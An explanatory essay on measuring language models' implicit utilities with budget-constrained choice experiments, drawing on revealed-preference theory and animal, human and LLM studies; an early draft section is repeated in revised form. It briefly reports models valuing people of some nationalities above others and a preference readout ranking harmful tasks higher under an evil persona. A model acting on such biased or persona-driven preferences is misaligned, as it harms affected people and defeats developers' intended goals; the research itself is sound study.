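# Measuring the implicit utilities of language models with budget-constrained choices, and testing whether they predict behaviour

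## What revealed preference means, and why it is applied to language models

Revealed preference is an approach in economics for inferring what people value from what they choose rather than from what they say. An economist records what someone buys at several different sets of prices, then checks whether a single ranking of the possible purchases could explain every choice. Since 2023, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on large language models. They give a model an imaginary budget, set prices for two outcomes, and record how it divides the money between them.

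A shopper has €12 a week to spend at a café where a coffee costs €3 and a pastry €2. Any combination of coffees and pastries is a bundle, and the bundles that cost €12 or less make up her budget set. Four coffees are in the set, but five are not. If she buys two coffees and three pastries when she could have bought four coffees for the same money, economists say that her bundle is revealed preferred to four coffees, and to every other bundle in her budget set. This inference assumes that she knew her options and chose the one she liked best, but it doesn't explain why she liked it.

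A utility function gives every bundle of goods a number, so that the bundle a shopper picks always has the highest number among those she can afford. In symbols, she maximises U(x) subject to p·x ≤ m, where x lists the quantities, p lists the prices, p·x is the total cost and m is the money she has. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a function with every number doubled would describe the same shopper.

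Some behaviour fits no utility function. Suppose she buys four coffees in the first week, then four pastries in the second, after the two prices swap. Each week, the bundle she didn't buy would have cost only €8, less than she spent. If she always prefers more to less, each bundle must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. Her tastes may have changed between the weeks, or she may just order whatever is most expensive.

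### From consumer theory to rats, monkeys and GPT

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the rule this shopper broke in 1938. It says that someone who reveals a preference for x over y should not on another occasion reveal one for y over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains, so that someone who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z should not then reveal one for z over x. Both men assumed that the researcher could see what a consumer would buy at every possible price, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) recount in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and found the exact condition under which a finite list of prices and purchases fits some utility function. In 1982 Hal Varian named the condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and gave a fast way to check it. Hands (2014), in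 *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework that contains several sharply different theories, and studies of language models also use the term somewhat loosely.

The test needs only choices, so it also works on subjects that cannot fill in a questionnaire. *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) found that animals consume more of a good when its price falls. *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats* (Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear, 1999) describes a later experiment in which the budget was a fixed number of lever presses and the price of a drink was the number of presses needed to get a given amount. One rat had 80 presses per session, and each press on either of two levers delivered 0.05 ml of flavoured sugar water. It drank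 on average 3.21 ml of strawberry and 0.79 ml of orange. The experimenters then halved the price of orange by doubling the amount delivered per press, and cut the budget to 73 presses, just enough for the rat to get the old mixture. The rat switched to 1.67 ml of strawberry and 3.96 ml of orange. The two choices are consistent because the new mixture would have taken about 113 presses at the old prices, more than the 80 available, so the rat had not rejected it when it chose the old mixture.

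These figures are averages over 28 days, though, and the rat's intake varied from day to day. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2022), in *Making sense of monkey business*, point out that most animal studies have tested whether average choices fit a utility function, rather than whether each choice does. The same problem arises with language models, which can also give different answers to the same question.

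A subject can pass a budget test and still respond to the frame, meaning any feature of wording, order or presentation that leaves the available outcomes unchanged. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught six capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs for food. When prices or budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases in line with GARP. But when offered two gambles with identical payoffs, they favoured the one that presented the good outcome as a bonus over the one that presented the bad outcome as a loss.

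In the standard experiment for people, used by Choi, Kariv and colleagues in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), subjects split tokens between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, with the exchange rate between the accounts drawn at random. People whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19 percent more household wealth. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) suggests that consistency in people is a set of several skills, in which case a high score in one kind of choice would be weak evidence about consistency in another.

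Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used the 25-round design to test GPT-3.5-Turbo, asking it to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The model's choices were more consistent than those of the 347 Americans who did the same tasks, but its consistency fell markedly when the experimenters stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point.

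### How a language model produces a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The program draws the next token from these probabilities. If a model scores "A" at 2 and "B" at 1, and no other token has a meaningful chance, it will answer A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature close to zero, it will almost always answer A, even if the scores are 2 and 1.9.

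Economists already had this formula. In a random-utility model, a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total, so better options win more often but not always. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that, with one standard form of noise, this rule is identical to the one a language model uses to sample tokens, with token scores in place of utilities. Researchers have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read token scores directly from a model whose internals are open. This equivalence does not establish that the scores represent values, however. The same experiments found that moving an option to a different place in the list can change its score. They also limited the model to a one-token answer. When a model reasons in writing first, it samples each token of its reasoning in the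 same random way, and the score of its final answer depends on what it happened to write.

Each conversation also starts fresh. A model in round 12 has no record of round 11 unless the experimenter includes the earlier exchange in the prompt, the text the model receives. Chatbots that appear to remember their users generally do so by adding stored notes to the prompt. A researcher can therefore ask a model the same question a hundred times without earlier rounds affecting its answers, which no one can do with a person. But apart from general knowledge from training, the model's only information about its situation is in the prompt. Its budget exists only as a description there, and it doesn't receive the goods it chooses.

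The prompt can also change whose choices the experiment measures. The GPT-3.5 experiment instructed the model to act as a human decision maker, so the answers may show only how the model pictures a human. In a more extreme case, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a utility function to two models' choices among tasks and trained a simple readout of the models' internal activity to predict it. The readout scored harmful tasks below harmless ones for the default assistant, but above them when the model played an evil character. A fitted utility function is therefore best taken to describe a model under a particular kind of prompt.

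### Three questions that often run together

Whether a model "has preferences" is three questions. Are its choices consistent with some utility function? If so, which function is it? Does that function predict what the model does elsewhere?

A model can pass every consistency test by spending half its points on each good, whatever the goods are, and this rule may be only a habit of arithmetic. Consistency also doesn't identify a single utility function, because a finite set of choices usually fits many, and a researcher who reports one has assumed the family it comes from. Even a function that fits the choices very well can fail to predict other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings that correctly predicted about 94 percent of choices left out of the fitting, yet promising the models an outcome they ranked highly did not make them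 write better. Conversely, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found models only partly consistent when making medical diagnoses, but the costs inferred from those decisions described the models' actions substantially better than the costs the models reported.

That last comparison depends on distinguishing three kinds of evidence. Self-reported preferences are the answers a model gives when asked about its preferences directly. *Value Leakage* (2026), for instance, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would personally enjoy an activity. Elicited utilities are the values a researcher fits to a model's choices in an experiment designed to measure them. Behaviour in a task is what the model does while carrying out a job, when nobody is asking about its preferences. *Value Leakage* also found that when a task led to a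 donation, how long models kept trying depended on who would receive the money.

Researchers disagree about which choices count as revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for choices with consequences. Its models had to perform whichever task they picked, and it classes a choice between two described outcomes as a stated preference. Buchanan and Foster apply the term to a model's one-letter answer to a hypothetical investment question. The stricter definition has some merit, because people in budget experiments are normally paid according to their choices and a model dividing imaginary points is not. But a model that has to do the task it chose may still not care which task it gets, so it seems better to report whether each experiment's choices had consequences than to make consequences part of the definition. Utilities fitted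 to either kind of choice are elicited utilities, and whether they predict other behaviour has to be tested separately.

### Why the answers matter

People increasingly let language models buy things, give advice and allocate resources on their behalf. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that AI shopping agents could handle $3–5 trillion of trade a year by 2030.

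 The rest of this answer replaces the draft above with the finished section.

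## What revealed preference means, and why it is applied to language models

Revealed preference is a method economists use to infer what people value from what they choose instead of from what they say. An economist records what someone buys at several sets of prices, then checks whether a single ranking of the possible purchases could explain all of the purchases made. Since 2023, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model an imaginary budget, set prices for two outcomes, and record how it divides the money between them.

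Suppose a shopper has €12 a week to spend at a café where a coffee costs €3 and a pastry €2. Any combination of coffees and pastries is a bundle, and the bundles that cost €12 or less make up her budget set. The set includes four coffees or six pastries, but not five coffees. If she buys two coffees and three pastries when she could have bought four coffees for the same money, economists say that her bundle is revealed preferred to four coffees, and to every other bundle in her budget set. This inference assumes that she knew her options and chose the one she liked best, but it doesn't explain why she liked it.

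A utility function gives every bundle a number so that the bundle the shopper picks always has the highest number among those she can afford. In symbols, she maximises U(x) subject to p·x ≤ m, where x lists the quantities, p lists the prices, p·x is the total cost and m is her budget. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all would describe the same choices.

Some behaviour fits no utility function. Suppose she buys four coffees in the first week. In the second week the two prices swap, and she buys four pastries. Four pastries would have cost her only €8 in the first week, and four coffees only €8 in the second. If she always prefers more to less, a fixed utility function would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other, which is impossible. Her tastes may have changed between the weeks, or she may just order whichever item is more expensive.

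### From consumer theory to rats, monkeys and GPT

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the rule this shopper broke in 1938. It says that someone who reveals a preference for x over y should not on another occasion reveal one for y over x. Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains in 1950, so that someone who reveals x over y and y over z should not then reveal z over x. Both men assumed that the researcher could see what a consumer would buy at every possible price (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and found the exact condition under which a finite list of purchases fits some utility function. In 1982 Hal Varian gave the condition its present name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and a fast way to check it, so researchers could run the test with only a table of prices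 and quantities. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework that includes several sharply different theories, and studies of language models also use the term somewhat loosely.

The test needs only choices, so it also works on subjects that cannot fill in a questionnaire. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that animals consume more of whatever becomes cheaper. *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats* (Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear, 1999) describes a later experiment in which lever presses served as the budget and the amount of drink per press set the price. One rat had 80 presses per session, and each press on either of two levers delivered 0.05 ml of flavoured sugar water. It drank on average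 3.21 ml of strawberry and 0.79 ml of orange. The experimenters then doubled the orange drop, which halved the price of orange, and cut the budget to 73 presses, just enough to get the old mixture. The rat switched to 1.67 ml of strawberry and 3.96 ml of orange. The two choices are consistent because the new mixture would have taken about 113 presses at the old prices, so the rat could not have chosen it with its original 80.

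These figures are averages over 28 days, though, and the rat's intake varied from day to day. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2022), in *Making sense of monkey business*, point out that most animal studies have tested whether average choices fit a utility function, rather than whether each individual choice does. The same problem arises with language models, which can also give different answers to the same question.

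For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught six capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs for food. When prices or budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases in line with GARP. But when they chose between two gambles with identical payoffs, they favoured the one that presented the good outcome as a bonus over the one that presented the bad outcome as a loss. So a subject can pass a budget test and still respond to the frame, meaning any feature of wording, order or presentation that leaves the available outcomes unchanged.

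Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large budget experiment on people. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the subject split tokens between two accounts along it. Subjects whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19 percent more household wealth. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) suggests that consistency in people is several skills rather than one general trait. If so, a high score in one kind of choice is weak evidence about consistency in another.

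Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the 25-round design to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They asked it to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. In four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The model's choices were more consistent than those of people in a parallel experiment, but they became much less consistent when the experimenters stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point.

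### How a language model produces a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The program then draws the next token from these probabilities. If a model scores the answer "A" at 2 and "B" at 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability, it will answer A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88 percent at 0.5. At temperatures close to zero it almost always answers A, and at zero it would always answer A even if the scores were 2 and 1.9.

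Economists already had this formula. In a random-utility model, a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the highest total, so options with higher utility are chosen more often, but not always. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that with one standard form of noise, this rule is identical to the one a language model uses to pick a token, with token scores in place of utilities. Researchers have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. This does not show that the scores are values, because in the same experiments, moving an option to a different place in the list could change its score. Buchanan and Foster also limited each model to a one-token answer. If a model reasons in writing first, it draws every token of its reasoning in the same random way, and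 the score of the final "A" depends on what it happened to write.

Each conversation also starts fresh. In round 12 of an experiment, a model has no record of round 11 unless the experimenter includes the earlier exchange in the prompt, the text the model receives. Chatbots that appear to remember their users generally do so by adding stored notes to the prompt. Starting fresh lets a researcher ask a model the same question a hundred times without boredom or learning affecting the answers, which is impossible with a person. But apart from general knowledge from training, the model's only information about its situation comes from the prompt. Its budget is only described there, and it doesn't receive the goods it chooses.

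The prompt can also change whose choices the experiment measures. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker, so its answers may reflect only its picture of a human. In a more extreme case, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a utility function to models' choices among tasks and trained a simple readout of the models' internal activity to predict it. The readout scored harmful tasks below harmless ones for the default assistant, but above them when the model played an evil character. A fitted utility function is therefore best taken to describe a model under a particular kind of prompt.

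### Three questions that often run together

Asking whether a model "has preferences" means asking whether its choices are consistent with some utility function, if so which one, and whether that function predicts what the model does elsewhere.

A model can pass every test of consistency by always splitting its points equally between two goods, whatever they are, and this may be only an arithmetic habit. Even when choices are consistent, a finite set of them usually fits many utility functions, so a researcher who reports one has chosen it from a family by assumption. A function that fits a model's choices well can also fail to predict its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings that correctly predicted about 94 percent of choices left out of the fitting, yet promising the models an outcome they ranked highly did not make them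 write better. Conversely, inferred preferences can be informative even when choices are not fully consistent. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found models only partly consistent when making medical diagnoses, but the preferences inferred from those decisions described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

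That last comparison requires distinguishing three kinds of evidence. Self-reported preferences are the answers a model gives when asked directly what it prefers. *Value Leakage* (2026), for instance, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would personally enjoy an activity. Elicited utilities are the values a researcher fits to a model's choices in an experiment designed to measure its preferences. Behaviour in a task is what the model does while carrying out a job, when nobody is asking about its preferences. In the same paper, for example, how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

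Researchers disagree about which choices count as revealed preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for choices with consequences. Their models had to start work on whichever task they picked, and they class a choice between two described outcomes as a stated preference. Buchanan and Foster call a single letter typed in answer to a hypothetical investment question a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues' distinction is reasonable, since people in budget experiments are normally paid according to their choices and a model dividing imaginary points is not. But a model that has to do the task it chooses may still not care which task it gets, so it seems better to report whether the choices in each experiment had consequences than to make consequences part of the definition. Utilities fitted to either kind of choice are elicited utilities,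 and whether they predict other behaviour has to be tested separately.

### Why the answers matter

People increasingly let language models make purchases, give advice and allocate resources for them. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cite a McKinsey estimate that commerce through AI agents could reach $3–5 trillion worldwide by 2030. Users cannot specify every trade-off in advance, and Buchanan and Foster argue that the model's own default fills the gaps. All twelve models in their investment experiment avoided risk, but to different degrees, so the same vague instruction can lead to quite different portfolios depending on the model.

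Inconsistent preferences can also cost an agent's user money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started, and a trader who noticed could repeat the cycle.

Another reason to study models' preferences is concern about misaligned goals, which are goals that a model picks up in training and that its developers did not intend. Studies that ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes have found that some models value people of certain nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman treat such rankings as a possible sign of misaligned goals. But a ranking that appears only when someone asks for it is a much smaller problem than one that affects what the model does in its work, and the choices alone don't show which kind a model has. Wang and colleagues add an ethical reason, that claims about the welfare of AI systems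 may depend on whether those systems have preferences.

### What a budget adds to asking "A or B?"

Changing the prices shows roughly how many pastries a coffee is worth to the shopper, while asking her "coffee or pastry?" shows only which she prefers. Suppose a pastry always costs €2, and she spends her whole budget on coffee when a coffee costs €6 or less, but switches entirely to pastries once it costs €7. If she values each extra coffee the same, one coffee is worth between 3 and 3.5 pastries to her.

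Researchers who use pairwise questions instead infer the strength of a preference from how often a model picks each option. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the typical gap between the most and least favoured types of question corresponded to the model picking the favourite 97 percent of the time. But these frequencies also depend on how random the model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, they carry almost no information about strength, because the model picks the higher-scoring option every time. Prices can still measure strength at that temperature, since even a model that chooses without randomness has to switch options at some price.

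Pairwise questions can also recover exchange rates if the quantities vary ("ten of these or fifteen of those?"), but more slowly than budget choices. A model that divides 100 points between two goods in whole points has 101 possible bundles, so one answer ranks its chosen bundle against the other 100. A budget also prevents the model from answering that everything matters a great deal. When rating ten charities, it could score them all 95 out of 100, which would be impossible if it had to divide 100 points among them.

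The drawback is that a model may treat a budget as an arithmetic exercise. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had a similar problem. It attached coin rewards to some options, so a model might simply have been collecting coins. The paper argues that pure coin-collecting would have produced the same behaviour in every model, whereas the models it tested differed. This is some evidence against that explanation, but models could also differ in how well they collect coins.

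## Designing the experiment: outcomes, prices and instructions

For example, a model might have 100 dollars to divide between vaccine doses and tree seedlings. In budget 1, a dose costs 1 dollar and a seedling 2 dollars, and the model buys 60 doses and 20 seedlings. In budget 2, the prices swap, and it buys 30 doses and 40 seedlings.

| | Price of A | Price of B | A bought | B bought | Spent on A | Spent on B |
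|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | $1 | $2 | 60 | 20 | $60 | $40 |
| Budget 2 | $2 | $1 | 30 | 40 | $60 | $40 |

When the price of doses doubled, the model bought half as many, so it spent 60 dollars on them both times. This could be a sensible response to the higher price, but the model may also have split its money 60/40 without using the prices at all. How much we can learn from such choices depends on what the experimenter asked and how.

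### Templates from experiments on people

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 economics students a set of questions about sharing tokens with a stranger. Each question stated how many tokens the student had, what a token was worth if kept, and what it was worth if passed on. In one question, the student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept or 2 points if passed on, so the stranger gained 2 points for every point the student gave up. In another, the student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept but only 1 if passed on. The students had calculators and saw the questions in random order. At the end, the experimenters picked one question at random and carried out the student's answer, paying 10 cents a point.

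In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) had subjects divide tokens between two accounts by clicking on a budget line on a computer screen. Only one of the accounts would pay out. Because clicking is quick, each person could face 50 budgets instead of the 8 or 11 in earlier experiments, which gave enough data to analyse each person separately. The pointer started at a random place on each line, so no answer served as the default. In their 2014 study, Choi and colleagues cut the rounds to 25 and added two practice rounds.

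The same graphical method can be used to study giving. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added budgets divided among the chooser and two strangers, which separate how much someone will sacrifice for others from how that person weighs one stranger against the other. A choice between doses and seedlings is closer to weighing two strangers, since the model gets neither.

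### Whose preferences the prompt asks for

The most direct approach is to ask the model what it prefers. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models to pick the set of answers to moral questions that best fitted their preferences. Some models object to this question. One picked an option and added, "This is just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences."

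Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the role of a human decision maker partly to prevent replies of this sort. The role also makes it sensible to offer goods such as meat and tomatoes, which a model has no use for. But it also makes it unclear whose preferences the choices show.

A third possibility is to have the model choose on behalf of a user. This is closest to how people use models, but the result depends heavily on what the prompt says about the user. The experiment mostly tests whether the model follows instructions if the prompt describes the user's tastes in detail, and measures the model's own default if the prompt leaves them out.

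Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested how assigned personas affect models' choices. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. No persona changed how consistent the models were in budget tasks. In games about sharing money and taking risks, however, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36 percent of comparisons, and occupations did so in 48 percent. A persona can therefore change a model's preferences without making them less consistent, and a consistency test won't detect the change. Wang and colleagues advise against personas unless the research question needs one. That seems right for the doses and seedlings, where the experimenter can simply ask which affordable combination the model prefers.

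### Outcomes of which more is better

When a model buys one bundle when another was cheaper, economists infer that it strictly prefers the one it bought, because it could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on a little more of something. This inference fails if the model places no value on extra units.

More doses and more seedlings are plausibly better, at least in quantities this small, as long as the prompt makes clear that the doses will reach people who need them and that someone will plant the seedlings. Otherwise the model has to fill in those details, and it might do so differently from one conversation to the next.

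Experimenters can also test the assumption that more is better. In one session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of points, for example 10 for the student and 130 for the stranger, and let the student choose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Anyone who wants more for both people should choose 10 cents. By this test, 23 percent of the students did not always prefer more, and some gave up their own money to reduce what the other person got. An equivalent test for a model would offer it 0 to 10 packages, each containing 10 doses and 130 seedlings, and a model that took fewer than 10 packages would not be treating more as better.

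The prompt also needs a rule for leftover money. If the model can save it, savings become a third good with an unmeasured value. If the model has to spend everything, its choices can't show whether it would have stopped buying sooner. It's probably best to require full spending in the main rounds and use the package question as a separate check.

### What the model spends, and whether any incentive is real

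Most studies of models use hypothetical money or points. Dollars are easy to understand, but a model may compare the stated prices with real ones and treat a vaccine dose priced at 1 dollar as a bargain or a mistake. Points avoid this problem but make the exercise look more like a puzzle.

In the human experiments, paying for one randomly chosen round gives people a reason to take every round seriously. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can't pay a model and can only describe a payment to it. Six of the twelve published experiments they reviewed described no payment. In their own tests, describing one didn't substantially change the consistency of any of the four models. They also suggest that models need incentives less than people do, because models may have no utility function of their own and so little reason to misreport it. That argument is weak here, because the experiment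 is meant to find out whether a model has something like a utility function. Their test result is better evidence, but it concerns only consistency and doesn't show that the choices themselves would stay the same.

Some experiments on people also don't pay for particular answers. Seror (2024), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, surveyed French respondents about politics without paying them for particular answers, because no answer was correct and paying for consistency would have rewarded what the survey was measuring. The drawback is that inconsistent answers may reflect low effort or confusion.

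An experimenter could give a model's choices real consequences by having a computer pick one round at random after the experiment, then buying and donating the doses and seedlings the model chose in that round. The model can't check that this will happen, so the promise affects its choices only to the extent that it believes the prompt. Still, *Value Leakage* found that models' persistence depended on who would receive a donation, so describing a donation can affect behaviour. If the prompt promises a donation, the experimenter should make it, because experimental economists avoid deceiving subjects and later models may read about the study.

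The model can also spend something that it needs for its work. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave models research tasks with a fixed budget and a price list: 18 units for a keyword search of local documents, 260 for a deep-research tool and 520 for calling a human. Overspending counted as failure. Unlike imaginary dollars, this budget affected whether the model succeeded, but models didn't necessarily respond to it. When the budget became large enough for the more expensive route, GPT-5.4 took that route in only 3 percent of cases, up from 0 percent. These choices are also harder to interpret, because a model that never buys deep research may be conserving its budget, or it may wrongly predict that the keyword search will succeed.

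If outcomes are priced in the tokens a model generates, the model may also misjudge the prices. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models partway through tasks how much more of their budget they would need. In all twenty pairings of model and task environment, underestimates were more common than overestimates. A model that misjudges a price is effectively choosing from a different budget set than the one the experimenter records. Charging a fixed price per tool call and showing a running balance in the prompt would reduce this error.

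### Free allocation or a menu

To allocate a budget freely, a model has to write down numbers, either the quantity of each good or the dollars to spend on each.

Asking the model for dollar amounts makes the arithmetic easy, because any two amounts that add up to 100 are valid and a program can convert them into quantities. It also makes it easy for the model to ignore the prices by always writing "60 and 40". However, a fixed split doesn't prove that the model ignored the prices. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, one subject spent nearly equal amounts on the two accounts in almost every round, which fits a standard utility function.

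Asking for quantities in some rounds would help show whether a model responds to prices. A model that ignores prices might well repeat "60 doses and 20 seedlings" in budget 2, where they would cost 140 dollars. A model with a stable preference for spending 60 percent on doses would have to switch to 30 doses and 40 seedlings. With whole units, some choices can't use the full budget. For example, 61 doses in budget 1 leave 39 dollars, which buys 19 seedlings with a dollar left over. The prompt can allow either fractional units or a dollar left unspent.

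A menu lists affordable bundles for the model to pick from, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues compared free allocation with a menu of 21 options, scoring consistency from 0 to 1. The menu made no significant difference for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, but for investment choices it lowered Llama's score from 0.95 to 0.85 and Qwen's from 0.98 to 0.90. A menu also leaves out most of the budget line, so it may not include the bundle the model prefers. The main reason to use menus is that models make arithmetic mistakes, and this reason is weaker now that models are much better at arithmetic.

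### Putting prices on survey answers

Seror's Priced Survey Methodology adapts the budget experiment to opinions, where a higher number on an agreement scale isn't better. Someone who mildly agrees with a statement may want to answer 6 out of 10, and both 3 and 9 would misrepresent her. In this method, a respondent first answers freely. She then answers the same questions many times under constraints that rule out her preferred combination of answers, and her compromises show which answers matter most to her.

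Suppose a respondent rates two statements 7 and 6. In one round, each point on either scale costs 1, so her original ratings would cost 13. The method sets her budget 4 lower, at 9. Her new ratings must add up to 9, and if she cares more about the first statement, she might give 6 and 3.

The next round starts from the top of both scales. Her free answers are 3 and 4 points below the maximum, so they would cost 7, but her budget is 3. Her new answers must add up to 17, which forces her to overstate her agreement. Another round might start from the top of the first scale and the bottom of the second. Her free answers would then cost 3 + 6 = 9, but her budget is 5. Her first answer must now be exactly 5 points higher than her second, so she can raise one only by raising the other. Varying both the prices and the starting corners narrows down her ideal answers from several directions.

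In the French survey, 469 people answered two questions about policy priorities in 19 such rounds. Linked sliders kept every answer within the constraint, and each round started from a randomly drawn answer.

The version for language models was larger. Seror used five moral statements, each with a scale from 0 to 5, such as whether withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. Five scales have 32 combinations of top and bottom ends. Seror paired each combination with five price lists, each doubling the price of a different answer, which made 160 constrained rounds with a budget of 12. Because models often made arithmetic errors, a program drew 100 affordable sets of answers at random, and the models picked from those. A model with perfectly stable views could still make inconsistent choices if its favourite set was missing.

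The method also needs its own measure of consistency. The usual score is calculated by shrinking every budget towards zero until the contradictions disappear, which is hard to adapt when budgets start from different corners. For the French survey, Seror instead calculated the largest share of rounds that a single pair of ideal answers could explain. The study of language models used the usual score, so it is risky to compare its scores with those from ordinary budget experiments. A study of a model's political or moral opinions probably needs this method and its separate measure, but an experiment with doses or seedlings doesn't.

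### How many budgets, and how they cross

A model's choices under two budgets can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross. If the model had 100 dollars in one round and 200 in the next at the same prices, the lines would be parallel and its choices could not be inconsistent.

The two budget lines in the example cross where the model buys 33⅓ of each good. Its choices contradict each other only if it buys fewer than 33⅓ doses when doses are cheap and fewer than 33⅓ seedlings when seedlings are cheap. Each bundle would then have been affordable, with money left over, when the model chose the other. Picking a point at random on each line would produce this contradiction only one time in nine, so passing a test with these two budgets is very weak evidence that a model's choices are consistent.

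Budget lines that cross at a shallow angle reveal more contradictions, but smaller ones. If the prices were 1 dollar and 1.10 dollars, a random chooser would contradict itself about 23 percent of the time, but its worst pair of choices would waste only 9 dollars per budget. With prices of 1 and 2 dollars, the worst pair would waste 50 dollars per budget. A good set of budgets therefore includes both shallow and steep crossings.

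Choi and colleagues drew budget lines at random from all those that reached at least 50 tokens on one axis and no more than 100 on either. Chen and colleagues reproduced this range for GPT-3.5 by making each of its 100 points worth between 10 cents and 1 dollar, with at least one of the two goods paying 50 cents or more. The 8 budgets that Andreoni and Miller first used would detect 78 percent of random choosers, and 11 would detect 95 percent. The 25 random lines in Choi and colleagues' 2014 experiment detected every random chooser they simulated, so 25 seems a sensible number for two goods.

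### Repetitions and fresh conversations

An experimenter can put all 25 budgets in one prompt, present them one after another in a single conversation, or start a new conversation for each. Wang and colleagues compared the first two. Putting everything in one prompt barely affected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but in the investment task it lowered Qwen's consistency score from 0.98 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.95 to 0.84. They recommend presenting the budgets one after another, as experiments with people do.

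If every round takes place in a single conversation, the model can see its earlier answers. A model that bought 60 dollars' worth of doses in round 1 may do the same in round 2 just to match, in which case its consistency would come from copying. Starting a new conversation for each round is a harder test, and it better shows whether a preference carries over between conversations. A single conversation is better for comparing models with people, who also remember their earlier choices.

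Repeating each budget shows how much a model's answers vary. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 24 runs of the investment task and 18 of the sharing task to detect a difference of 0.01 in the consistency score, and they ran 100 of each. They also recommend using each model's default temperature and fixing the random seed, the number that sets the program's random draws. But the same seed and prompt can produce the same answer every time, so it's better to use a different seed for each repetition and record it.

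### Checks and rules for bad answers

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 three comprehension questions before the investment task, such as what return it would get from 90 points in one asset and 10 in the other. It answered correctly in all 25 trials of each question, but in one sample answer it also calculated the expected return of the whole portfolio. If an answer like that stays in the conversation, it may make the model more likely to maximise expected returns, so it is better to ask comprehension questions in a separate conversation.

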